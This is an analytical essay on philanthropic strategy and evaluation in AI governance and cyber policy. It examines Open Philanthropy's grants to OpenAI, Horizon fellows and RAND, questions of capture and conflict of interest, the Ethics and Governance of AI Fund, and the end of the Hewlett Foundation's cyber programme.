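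The public mostly sees short grant notes, which typically give the recipient, the amount, the purpose and sometimes a brief reason. Outsiders can't tell from these notes alone what staff predicted, how likely they thought success was, or whether the grant met their expectations. Outsiders also can't see which applicants Open Philanthropy rejected, although those applicants would make a very useful comparison group.

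Hewlett is easier to check in this respect because it intends to publish at least a summary or presentation of every evaluation. Its evaluators are not fully independent, since the program staff responsible for a strategy choose them, manage their work and review their reports before publication. In that review, staff are supposed to check for sensitive information and legal problems.

### The dispute over fixed outcomes

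A marker is useful only if staff can say roughly what progress will look like. *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* (Kania, Kramer and Russell, 2014) argued that staff often can't do this for complicated social problems. The three had helped hundreds of funders and were often disappointed by the results. They objected to the assumption that outcomes come from a chain of causes that funders can predict, attribute to particular grants and repeat. A multi-year plan commits a funder to one outcome, even though the chance of achieving it and the reasons for wanting it may change. Logic models also tend to leave out the relationships between governments, companies and charities that determine what happens.

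Their alternative was an emergent strategy, in which a funder keeps a broad aim but changes its approach as events unfold. This was a considerable shift for Mark Kramer. In 1999 he and Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, had urged foundations to focus on a few clear goals.

In their published responses, Jodi Nelson and Darren Walker doubted that the choice was so stark. Nelson compared the argument to the old complaint that the logical framework, a planning tool Western aid donors adopted in the 1990s, was too linear for the real world. It remained the standard tool despite that complaint. Walker, the Ford Foundation's president, thought philanthropy had trapped itself in a false choice between being strategic and being undisciplined.

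Brest defended strategic philanthropy the following year at a symposium on why more funders had not adopted it. If few funders practised it, its defenders could fairly say that critics were blaming the method for the failures of funders who had used it badly or not at all. Replying to Brest in SSIR, Kramer conceded that clear objectives, evidence and course corrections were hard to object to, but he thought the real disagreement was about what "goal" and "strategy" meant. Another reply in SSIR went further, arguing that Brest's expected return mindset treated social change like a business deal or a controlled experiment.

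In 2016 Hal Harvey, who had written a book on strategic philanthropy with Brest, published an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy regretting that he had promoted the idea. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Strategic Philanthropy Crowd* called it a "half-stepped letter" and suspected that people like Harvey would impose their plans on everyone else again if they got the chance. By 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Is Strategic Philanthropy Heartless?*, he and Brest were saying that the second edition of their book "doubles down" on strategy. They did accept that funders could cause trouble for grantees. In *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities. Here's a Solution*, they described confusion over whether the funder's or the grantee's strategy should take priority as a threat to good results.

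Kramer's doubts had grown by June 2024, when he and the writer Steve Phillips presented a new critique, recorded in FSG's *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong Webinar Transcript* (2024). They wanted philanthropy to give people more economic and political power to solve their own problems, and to rely less on solutions that foundations had chosen. Humanity AI's call in September 2026 similarly asked affected communities to set the agenda. A defender of strategic philanthropy can answer that giving people power is also a goal, and that a funder should still check whether its grants achieve it.

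The 2014 criticism is the most useful part of this argument for a new policy field. A funder writing a five-year AI plan in early 2022 would have relied on assumptions that were out of date before the end of the year. But emergent strategy makes hype harder to detect, because a funder that keeps changing its goals can end up claiming credit for whatever the field happened to achieve. Staff can partly remedy this by recording the date and reason for each change of plan before they know how it turned out.

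### Judging the advocates

Steven Teles, whose history of the conservative legal movement influenced Karnofsky, wrote *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) with Mark Schmitt. They argued that politics is too unpredictable for a single win or loss to show much about an advocate. An election or a scandal can make a well-run campaign fail or a mediocre one succeed. Advocates also can't safely repeat a successful tactic, because their opponents learn from it.

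Teles and Schmitt therefore wanted funders to judge the advocates themselves over a long period. A good organisation understands the political situation, adapts when its opponents do, and has influence with decision-makers. Judging this takes experience and good contacts, so they called evaluation a craft.

Their method is well suited to a subject that suddenly becomes popular. An evaluator could read what an AI policy organisation wrote in 2021, when few officials were asking for it, and check whether the technical claims were right and the proposals were specific enough to use. The evaluator could then look at what the organisation did in 2023, when demand was much higher. A group that took up AI only after ChatGPT might still be excellent, but it couldn't claim to have prepared for that demand.

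The method depends heavily on whom the evaluator asks. In a small field, the people best placed to judge an organisation may be its friends, its rivals or recipients of the same funder's money. An organisation can also be very good at advocating a bad policy, so Open Philanthropy would have to judge the policy separately.

### AI governance after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public interest in AI rose sharply. Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift to RAND the following April. Anyone who simply compared AI governance in 2020 and 2024 would credit Open Philanthropy with much of the change that ChatGPT caused.

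Some measures are too broad to be of much use. Holley and Carr reported that the Walton Family Foundation had learned not to judge its small projects in a Mississippi Delta community by annual changes in the community's poverty rate. A business incubator might help some people out of poverty without visibly changing the rate. The number of AI bills in Congress is likewise too broad to measure the effect of one funder's grants.

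Better evidence would start with a baseline from before November 2022, covering how many people worked on AI governance, where they worked and who paid them. It would have to include organisations the funder did not support. Suppose the funded organisations grew from 100 staff to 300, while similar unfunded organisations grew from 50 to 125. If the funded group would have grown at the same rate as the unfunded group without grants, multiplying its staff by 2.5, it would have reached 250, so the grants added 50 people. If it would instead have added 75 people, as the unfunded group did, it would have reached only 175, so the grants added 125. The data alone wouldn't be enough to tell which assumption is right.

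Both estimates could be wrong for two other reasons. Funders try to choose organisations that are about to do well, which makes their grants look more effective than they are. Unfunded organisations may also hire people whom funders trained, which would make the grants look less effective than they are.

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help with the first problem, because both groups lived through the same boom. Another option is to compare AI fellows with biosecurity fellows, since the first Technology Policy Fellowship class included both. If the AI fellows did much better afterwards, the news about AI might explain the difference. Fifteen people are too few for this comparison, and the pandemic had raised interest in biosecurity, but several years of fellows might be enough.

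To trace a particular policy to a grantee, researchers can also look for the grantee's proposal in drafts of the law, check that the grantee published it first, and ask officials where they got the idea. Officials who have no connection with the funder are the best witnesses. Even if the idea came from the grantee, someone else might have suggested the same thing a month later.

The grants and the boom may also have depended on each other. Suppose the grants alone would have led to 2 good policies and the boom alone to 10, but together they led to 20 because trained people were ready when officials wanted help. Then 10 policies would be missing without the grants and 18 without the boom, which adds up to 28, more than the 20 that exist. So Hewlett's answer that it did both may be accurate for cyber policy, but a funder in this example should claim only 10 of the 20 policies.

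Hype can make either model look more successful than it is. A strategic funder with nine markers might see most of them improve in the same year and count each as separate evidence of progress, when one event caused all the improvements. A hits-based funder needs only a few big successes, and a boom makes some organisations prominent, which the funder can then present as hits. If a funder supports 30 of the 100 organisations in a field, chosen at random, and five of the 100 later become famous by luck, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of the five is a grantee.

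Even the arrival of other funders, the best of the three cyber tests, is hard to interpret. Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100M Initiative Targeting AI, Biotechnology and Quantum Security* describes the new initiative as extending Hewlett's own work on cybersecurity and nuclear security. A simple count of new money in the field would make it look like a success for Open Philanthropy. To claim credit for any of that money, Open Philanthropy would need evidence that its grantees had influenced Hewlett's decision.

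## Guarding against capture

When the people best placed to judge a grantee depend on the same funder, the funder can learn very little from their praise, even if it is honest. Capture often starts this way, with a field's work shifting towards the interests or opinions of a funder, a company or a closed circle of colleagues without anyone ordering it.

### Three forms of capture and their signs

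A funder can capture a field by controlling what people in it may say. It can do this crudely by asking for changes to a report, but choosing whom to pay can be enough. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split on whether governments should license advanced AI, and a funder creates jobs for 50 more who favour licensing. Two-thirds of the field now favours licensing, though nobody has changed their mind, and an official who phones an expert at random will probably hear that view. Signs of this kind of capture include an organisation that gets nearly all its money from one source and a field that publishes almost nothing its main funder would dislike.

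Companies can offer researchers jobs, data and meetings with executives as well as grants. The best sign that companies have captured a field is how far its recommendations go. If researchers often propose voluntary principles and technical tests but almost never propose banning a profitable product, company influence may be the reason. The ban may also be a bad idea, so an outsider has to look at the arguments as well as the money.

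A funder's friends can shape its grants without meaning to do anyone a favour. They suggest applicants, vouch for them and argue that their critics are wrong. Signs of this include advisers who work for the applicant and a portfolio in which most recipients came through personal contacts rather than open calls. This can happen without anyone profiting, so a rule against financial conflicts of interest won't prevent it.

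### Karnofsky's defence of close ties

In his 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky argued against putting "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. He thought the people most helpful in finding unusual grants would often share the funder's view of the issue, and that specialists with long experience in a field would have friends in it. Because a few grants might produce most of the benefit, ignoring these people could do more harm than listening to them.

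He used himself as an example. He was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he shared a house with others who had similar interests. If his friends could neither advise him nor apply for grants, he would lose the opinions he valued most. He admitted that such ties greatly increased the risk of poor judgement, and listed five safeguards:

1. Tell the people deciding on a grant about any relevant connections.
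2. Actively look for other viewpoints and the best counterarguments.
3. Have key staff understand the most important issues themselves, as far as practical, so that they do not rely on friends and advisers.
4. Keep asking how relationships might be distorting the funder's view.
5. Get the opinion of staff who have no such relationships.

These five precautions are sensible, but none gives a person without ties the power to stop a grant. Karnofsky expected that even after taking all of them, he would sometimes want to back a project that his friends loved and outsiders ignored.

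Agreement among friends is weak evidence. Suppose each of five advisers has a 70 percent chance of judging a grant correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If they all formed the same opinion by talking to one another, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, and the funder will probably feel more confident than it should. If a few grants produce most of the benefit, as Karnofsky argues, a biased decision about one very large grant can also do more damage than many small mistakes.

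### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Eleven months after the essay appeared, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit that aimed to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. When it asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

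Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended less on the money than on the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage both research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and analysis of future policy problems. Staff also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only studied the risks.

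The grant page ended with a disclosure that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy clearly followed the first of Karnofsky's safeguards, and went further by telling the public. It also made some effort on the second, as staff talked to other AI labs and safety organisations and published an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer. The third safeguard looks much weaker. Open Philanthropy had concluded, largely from the views of its technical advisers, that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies best suited to such a partnership. At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, and the published account doesn't show whether staff without ties to OpenAI supported the grant.

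Karnofsky's relationships may well have made the partnership easier to arrange, but the case for a seat on OpenAI's board did not require him to fill it. Open Philanthropy could have proposed a director with no family or household connection to OpenAI's staff and kept most of the influence it wanted.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI drew immediate criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought that if $30 million was not much money to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, and suggested this was an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also wanted some legitimacy, since it hoped that working with a leading AI developer would make research on AI risk more respectable. Both may have got what they wanted, which is a good reason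 to be cautious about either's opinion of the other.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important. By October 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it, more than 400 times the size of the grant. It is much harder to tell whether Karnofsky's few years on the board made OpenAI safer, because boards deliberate in private and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without him. Anyone who thinks OpenAI helped start a dangerous race would also have to count whatever the grant contributed to OpenAI's growth as a harm.

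The conflict of interest also continued after the grant ended. Dario and Daniela Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Karnofsky married Daniela. By 2023 Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy, which had first tried to influence OpenAI, now had close ties to the people running Anthropic while it funded work on how governments should regulate both companies.

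### Politico's reports on fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico described these connections in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Three senators working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives and researchers.

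A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That is only partly fair, because Open Philanthropy published many of its grants and Horizon listed its fellows and their backgrounds on its website. But a voter who contacted a senator's office about AI would have had no reason to know that a nonprofit was paying the person who replied. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

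Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found a fellowship document from August 2022 that welcomed candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risk, though it also said that applicants did not need any particular worldview. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said his organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the beginning. His account is hard to reconcile with the 2021 recruiting material, which presented the fellowship as Open Philanthropy's own, although Levine said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants.

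Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, wanted a stricter rule that would keep fellows from working on issues in which their funder had a policy interest. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but it would also stop an AI fellow paid by an AI funder from working on AI, which is the main reason to have such a fellow.

#### Who would gain from licensing

The most serious charge was that the network's policies would help AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the rules would apply to the most powerful models, so they would burden the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage.

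Both arguments can be right at different stages of a company's growth. Suppose a licence costs $10 million to obtain. A company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice, while a start-up with $20 million would lose half its money. The start-up is better off as long as it builds small models that need no licence. Once it tries to catch up with OpenAI, it has to pay for one, which protects the companies already building large models.

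The AI companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it that June because it looked like "picking winners". This makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's grantees were simply promoting what Anthropic wanted. They could still have been influenced more subtly, by spending so much time with AI developers that they came to see the developers' problems as the important ones.

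#### RAND and the executive order

In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift to RAND, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not yet final. A spokesperson said the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations, because strict rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

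A second Politico article that year covered RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI. Officials regularly ask think tanks for technical help, so RAND's involvement alone isn't a sign of capture. Better tests would be whether RAND held the same views before the gifts and whether its researchers felt free to publish opposing ones. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, also joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic in September 2023. RAND said that it had reviewed the appointment and that he had no financial interest in the company.

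Georgetown's CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's money, including $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Both points could be true even though CSET would struggle to survive without its main donor. In 2017, Open Philanthropy said it often hesitated to provide too large a share of a grantee's budget, and that it was less comfortable with its share of its other AI grantees' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's.

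Politico documented unusual access and many personal ties. It did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to help an AI company, or that Open Philanthropy had told a grantee what to conclude. Such evidence would be hard to find even if it existed, which is why the ties matter. But the article is better evidence that a funder's circle had become influential than that companies controlled that circle.

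#### Criticism from the right

Most critics in 2023 worried that fear of future disasters would distract Congress from present harms. By 2025 conservatives were attacking the same network for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon's origins to the dispute over restricting exports of advanced chips to China. National security hawks also supported these restrictions, as the newspaper acknowledged, so a fellow who favoured them was not necessarily repeating a funder's opinion.

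Conservatives had a stronger complaint about which organisations could get money. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. They said they passed such proposals to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Critics replied that the other donors turned down most recommendations, and that conservatives had little reason to start organisations the field's main donor might refuse to fund. This is a fairly clear case of a funder shaping which views are represented in a field without asking any grantee to change its views.

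The arrangement that drew these complaints was still in place in the summer of 2026, when Horizon recruited again.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Several foundations set up a broader fund, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, in January 2017, two months before the OpenAI grant. It began with $27 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar created with his wife, gave $10 million each, together 74 percent of the total. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and Hewlett and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

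The money therefore came mostly from people who had made fortunes in technology, one of whom, Reid Hoffman, was also on Microsoft's board. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, an article about the new fund, noted how much of the money for watching over AI came from the technology industry.

The two host institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would also join the three largest donors on the board that distributed the money. Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, said in MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* that they had decided to create "a dynamic network" instead of an institution.

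#### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left in August 2019, after Ito apologised for taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, an essay in The Intercept, that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley campaign to avoid legally enforceable restrictions.

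Ochigame distinguished between leaving a technology to voluntary principles, requiring technical adjustments that do not much reduce profits, and restricting or banning it. Companies would accept the first two but opposed restrictions and bans. Several cities had banned their own governments from using facial recognition, for example, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that required tests for bias. Ochigame thought most well-funded research on AI ethics supported the companies' position by treating unfairness as a technical fault that better data could fix.

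The most detailed evidence concerned the Partnership on AI, a group founded by five large technology companies, which the Media Lab had joined. In 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded that courts should not use these tools at all. They thought the draft made the tools look acceptable by listing requirements for using them responsibly, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership would "water down" his group's objections, but the Media Lab stayed. Ochigame also saw Ito criticise technology executives in a friendly way while asking them for money.

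Ochigame conceded that some of the research was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences, and that the Partnership's final statement reported that many experts opposed detaining people on the basis of a score alone. None of the major companies in the Partnership sold those pretrial tools, so the case is clearer evidence that an industry group favoured technical fixes than that companies were protecting a product.

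#### What the fund paid for

Ito did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The strongest answer to Ochigame comes from the fund's later evaluation. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), consultants at Caribou Digital, found that the money had helped to pay for the sort of restriction the industry opposed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts used its grant to hire a lawyer for its campaign against government face surveillance, which contributed to eight local bans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation worked on a New York City law that forced the police to disclose their surveillance technology. The two hosts themselves urged Massachusetts legislators to examine pretrial algorithms more closely, and the legislators changed their bill.

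These are good counterexamples, but they aren't typical grants. Universities received 80 percent of the money and advocacy organisations received 5 percent. The evaluators also found that some grantees could not discuss their influence on companies, because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared damaging the relationship. These researchers may be improving a company's products, but the public cannot rely on them to report the products' flaws.

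The evaluation has its own weaknesses. The fund's managers and donors commissioned it, and the consultants relied heavily on grantees' accounts of their own success. Only eight of the 37 grantees surveyed replied, although the consultants also interviewed 25.

On this evidence, Ochigame's charge applies better to the Partnership on AI than to the fund. Later academic work has continued the criticism. In *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes universities as suppliers of ethics and technology companies as the buyers. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's essay in *Economies of Virtue*. The reprint shows that other scholars found the argument important, but it adds no evidence about where the fund's money went.

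The fund's spending points to a different problem:

| How the fund chose recipients | Awards | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two hosts | 5 | $14.5 million | 62% |
| Grants found through the networks of the hosts and the fund's director | 29 | $8.1 million | 35% |
| Open call | 7 | $0.75 million | 3% |

Although the fund had a broad subject and several donors, about 97 percent of its money went to the hosts or to people whom they or the director already knew how to find. The director, Tim Hwang, had previously led Google's public policy work on AI. When Ito resigned his posts in 2019, he was also on the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the fund's main donors. The same circle could keep receiving the money without anyone acting dishonestly. The evaluators said the organisers had wanted to move quickly in the Silicon Valley manner, without an overly formal selection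 process.

### Hewlett's corporate partners

The Hewlett Foundation described itself as "a neutral player not motivated by profit" in cyber policy, but it sometimes worked alongside companies that were not neutral. It joined Microsoft and Mastercard as a core funder of the CyberPeace Institute, which investigates cyberattacks and helps victims. Each core funder pledged up to $5 million, according to The Hill's *Microsoft, Mastercard, Hewlett Foundation launch institute to investigate cyberattacks*. MSSP Alert noted that the institute's website also listed Facebook as a contributor.

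There are good reasons to take company money for this work. Technology companies see attacks first and often have to repair the damage. But an honest investigation may find that a sponsor's own software let the attackers in. The institute tried to limit any one sponsor's influence by allowing no organisation to provide more than a third of its money.

That rule protects the institute from one dominant donor, but not from an industry. If Microsoft and Mastercard each gave a third, companies would supply two-thirds of the budget without breaking the rule. A cap on the combined share from companies with an interest in the findings would be harder to meet but would protect the institute better.

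### Money from AI companies in 2026

The donors in these earlier cases mostly made their money before the AI boom, although Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Some of the new money comes directly from the value of AI companies, so the policies a grantee recommends can affect how much the donor can give.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, is the largest example. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of its roughly $130 billion in assets was a 26 percent stake in the business. If a new law reduced the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper, more than 300 times the $40.5 million it gave nonprofits in an early round of grants. Don Howard, the president of the James Irvine Foundation, called those grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. He was criticising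 the foundation's lack of generosity, but a much larger programme could create a bigger problem if AI policy organisations came to depend on it.

Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and that the foundation had not named an executive director by mid-year. The foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission, so its directors would mostly be supervising themselves. They would also control grants to outside organisations that might otherwise criticise the company.

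Donors with Anthropic shares face a similar conflict, even if they intend to give everything away. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment back into philanthropy. That removes the motive of private gain, which was an important part of the accusation against him. But suppose a donor holds $1 billion in AI shares and gives away $50 million a year. A safety law that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the donor two years of grants. A sincere donor could easily conclude that the company's success was good for safety because it paid for so much safety work. Selling the shares before giving would greatly reduce this conflict, but the donor would give up any later increase in their value.

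More donors could still help. Where the AI companies disagree, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over licensing, organisations funded by each side could check each other's claims. A proposal that would cost both companies money, such as strict liability for damage caused by their models, would need support from someone who owned shares in neither. Foundations like Hewlett and members of Humanity AI are therefore more useful to the field than their share of its funding would suggest.

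### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Disclosure has at least let outsiders object. Benjamin Hoffman could criticise the OpenAI grant within weeks because Open Philanthropy had published its terms, and Politico relied partly on Horizon's own website to identify the fellows. Small disclosures also help. The Intercept told readers that Omidyar was one of its funders, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy disclosed Hewlett's support when it wrote about the same AI fund. But publishing the relationships behind the OpenAI grant did not stop it, and disclosure fails when money passes through donor-advised funds, as some of Horizon's has.

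The evidence for funding organisations that are willing to oppose powerful interests is more direct. The ACLU of Massachusetts could point to bans that its opponents did not want, which anyone can check in public records. A funder that wants to know whether people in its field are free to disagree can look for similar cases in its own portfolio, including grantees that have publicly opposed the funder.

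Independent income probably helps too. Access Now, a digital rights group that received money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, left the Partnership on AI in 2020. It said publicly that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. The Media Lab had privately reached a similar opinion two years earlier but stayed. Its director was seeking money from technology executives at the time. This contrast is what one would expect if fundraising made the difference, but two organisations are too few to prove that it did.

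Open calls are a cheap way to find people outside a funder's circle, although the fund tried only one and gave it 3 percent of the money. Etulain and colleagues recommended surveying a field before choosing grantees and capping the number of grants to any one type of organisation. Karnofsky's internal safeguards may also work, but outsiders could judge them only if a funder published more about its decisions, such as how often staff without ties to an applicant had opposed a grant and what happened next.

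Replacing privately paid advisers with government staff is a more expensive remedy. Zwetsloot said that, ideally, government offices would have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped programmes like Horizon would eventually become unnecessary. The Senate Commerce Committee has already hired its Horizon fellow as a full-time staff member.

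## What remained when Hewlett's cyber programme ended

When the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow, it took over the cost of an expert whom private donors had first paid for. Hewlett planned to stop funding cyber policy at the end of 2023, so it needed universities and other donors to take over the cost of a whole field in a similar way. Otherwise, much of what it had built would shrink or close.

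Over ten years the programme spent $163.6 million, according to Informing Change. About $157 million went to 344 grants, and the other $6.6 million went to 74 contracts for work Hewlett commissioned directly. The average grant was about $456,000, but a few very large grants raised the average. The three founding university grants made up 29 percent of the grant money, and four closing grants to colleges came to more than $20 million. The remaining grants averaged roughly $270,000, enough to employ perhaps one or two researchers for a year.

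### Preparing to leave

The programme had an end date from the start, although Hewlett postponed it by five years. Staff helped grantees prepare by supporting their fundraising and offering them consultants. Informing Change thought more grantees might have used the consultants if Hewlett had explained more clearly what each could do.

Hewlett's grantees probably needed the help with fundraising. One grantee praised Hewlett for letting new staff learn "without the pressure of having to go out and immediately raise money". That is an advantage in a young field, but an organisation that has never had to raise money will find it hard to start when its main donor leaves.

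Hewlett's grants to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity show how it reduced its support. Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2014) records a founding grant of $15 million over 60 months, or $3 million a year. Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2023) records a grant of $300,000 for 12 months in May 2023, a tenth of the original annual rate. The centre also thanked Hewlett for adding to its reserves that year.

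Hewlett could have made the founding grant an endowment. At a five percent payout, $15 million would have provided $750,000 a year indefinitely, a quarter of what the centre could spend each year in its early years. That would have paid for a much smaller centre, but Hewlett's departure would have put it at little risk. Hewlett chose to build a larger centre quickly and leave it to find other donors.

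### Four late grants

In 2020 Hewlett hired the consultants Jodi Nelson and Claire McGuinnes to evaluate the university programmes. They found that none of the universities Hewlett funded was a minority-serving institution, a category that includes historically Black colleges. According to the Hewlett Foundation, they recommended funding such colleges directly instead of giving the money to mostly white universities that would work with them.

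Hewlett followed this advice in March 2023, nine months before the programme closed, by announcing more than $20 million for Florida A&M University, Spelman College, Florida International University and Turtle Mountain Community College. The foundation reported that program officer Eli Sugarman called the grants a "capstone" to earlier work on diversity. Turtle Mountain, a tribal college in North Dakota that already taught a two-year cybersecurity degree, would add a bachelor's degree in cyber law and policy. Spelman would create a minor and help its students go on to graduate degrees elsewhere.

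Two of the grants, recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *FAMU* (2023) and *Spelman College* (2023), provide $5 million each over 60 months. They run until March 2028, more than four years after the programme ended. The colleges therefore have time to establish courses, but they missed most of the introductions and meetings that earlier grantees had found useful. For that reason, some of the people Informing Change interviewed wished Hewlett had made these grants sooner.

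Florida A&M's progress by December 2025 was mixed. *FAMU Cyber Policy Institute Expands AI, Cybersecurity Initiatives with Hewlett Foundation Support* (Johnson, 2025) described four faculty fellows, a series of public classes on AI and two new certificate programmes in cyber policy and AI. More than halfway through the grant, the institute had an interim director and was still developing its cyber policy degree. Its first ten student interns had worked on an AI product for a group of companies, which was useful training but not obviously in policy. The institute had applied for other grants, and Johnson, who was writing for the university, reported no awards.

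Degree programmes are probably the best thing for these grants to leave behind, because a college can pay for a popular degree out of tuition, whereas a speaker series or a research fellowship usually needs a donor every year.

### What the evaluators found in 2023

Informing Change began its evaluation in the summer of 2022 and published a summary in October 2023. Its staff read internal memos, earlier evaluations and outside studies of the field. They also conducted interviews and used survey data from Camber Collective, which had carried out the 2016 evaluation.

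They concluded that the field was stronger and better connected than in 2014. Enrolment had risen in the cyber programmes Hewlett funded, and other universities had started their own. One expert said there was "definitely a cyber pipeline I didn't use to see". Hewlett's money had also helped create new groups at think tanks, which hired researchers to study developments such as AI. Some of these researchers later took government jobs. Journalists understood cyber policy better after training that Hewlett and others had paid for, but interviewees disagreed about how much policymakers and the public had learned from the improved coverage.

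Technical and policy experts still did not work together closely enough, and employers still wanted few graduates with cyber policy expertise. The low demand is more worrying, because a university will struggle to keep attracting students to a degree that does not lead to jobs.

Many interviewees were confident that the university programmes would last, but Informing Change called it "unclear" whether the think tanks and other nonprofits had enough money to survive Hewlett's departure. This difference makes sense because once a university has created a permanent post, the salary becomes part of its ordinary budget, while a think tank usually has to persuade donors to pay for the same researcher again every few years.

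The university programmes were also at some risk. Nelson and McGuinnes had found in 2020 that tenure decisions gave scholars little reason to do interdisciplinary work, and that programmes struggled to get money and support from university leaders. Camber had heard similar things about tenure four years earlier. Younger researchers may leave a centre for departments that will promote them, even if the university keeps the centre's name.

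### How far to trust the findings

Hewlett commissioned the evaluation, and its grantees supplied much of the evidence. One grantee told the evaluators, "To the extent we've done anything, that was all because of Hewlett." This praise also suggests that the grantee's organisation may not last without Hewlett.

Grantees had less reason to flatter Hewlett when it was about to leave, although many could still apply to its other programmes. They also had some reason to exaggerate their financial troubles, because the evaluators were writing partly for foundations that might replace Hewlett. The doubt about think tanks is therefore plausible, but less impartial than it seems. The criticism of Hewlett's own conduct is easier to believe, because neither the evaluators nor their client had much to gain from inventing it.

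The lack of a comparison is a larger weakness. In its summary, Informing Change reported that enrolment had risen, but not by how much, or whether it had risen faster than at universities with no Hewlett grant. Nelson and McGuinnes had mapped programmes at both kinds of university in 2020, so a later evaluator could have counted the students at the same universities.

The Hewlett Foundation was confident that its programme had been "indispensable" in building the field, but conceded that proving this was "more challenging" and that attribution was "notoriously elusive". It cited the evaluation as evidence that the programme had played a "unique and critical role", but the evaluators' summary credited Hewlett only with "significant impacts". The evaluators added that the field's gains were worth celebrating whether Hewlett had contributed to them directly or indirectly.

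Without Hewlett, the field would probably have been smaller and less focused on policy, but it would still have existed. Wealthy donors were already giving universities money for cybersecurity. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* noted a $15 million gift from Robert and Renee Belfer for a cyber project at Harvard, as large as any of Hewlett's founding grants.

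### Whether Hewlett kept other funders away

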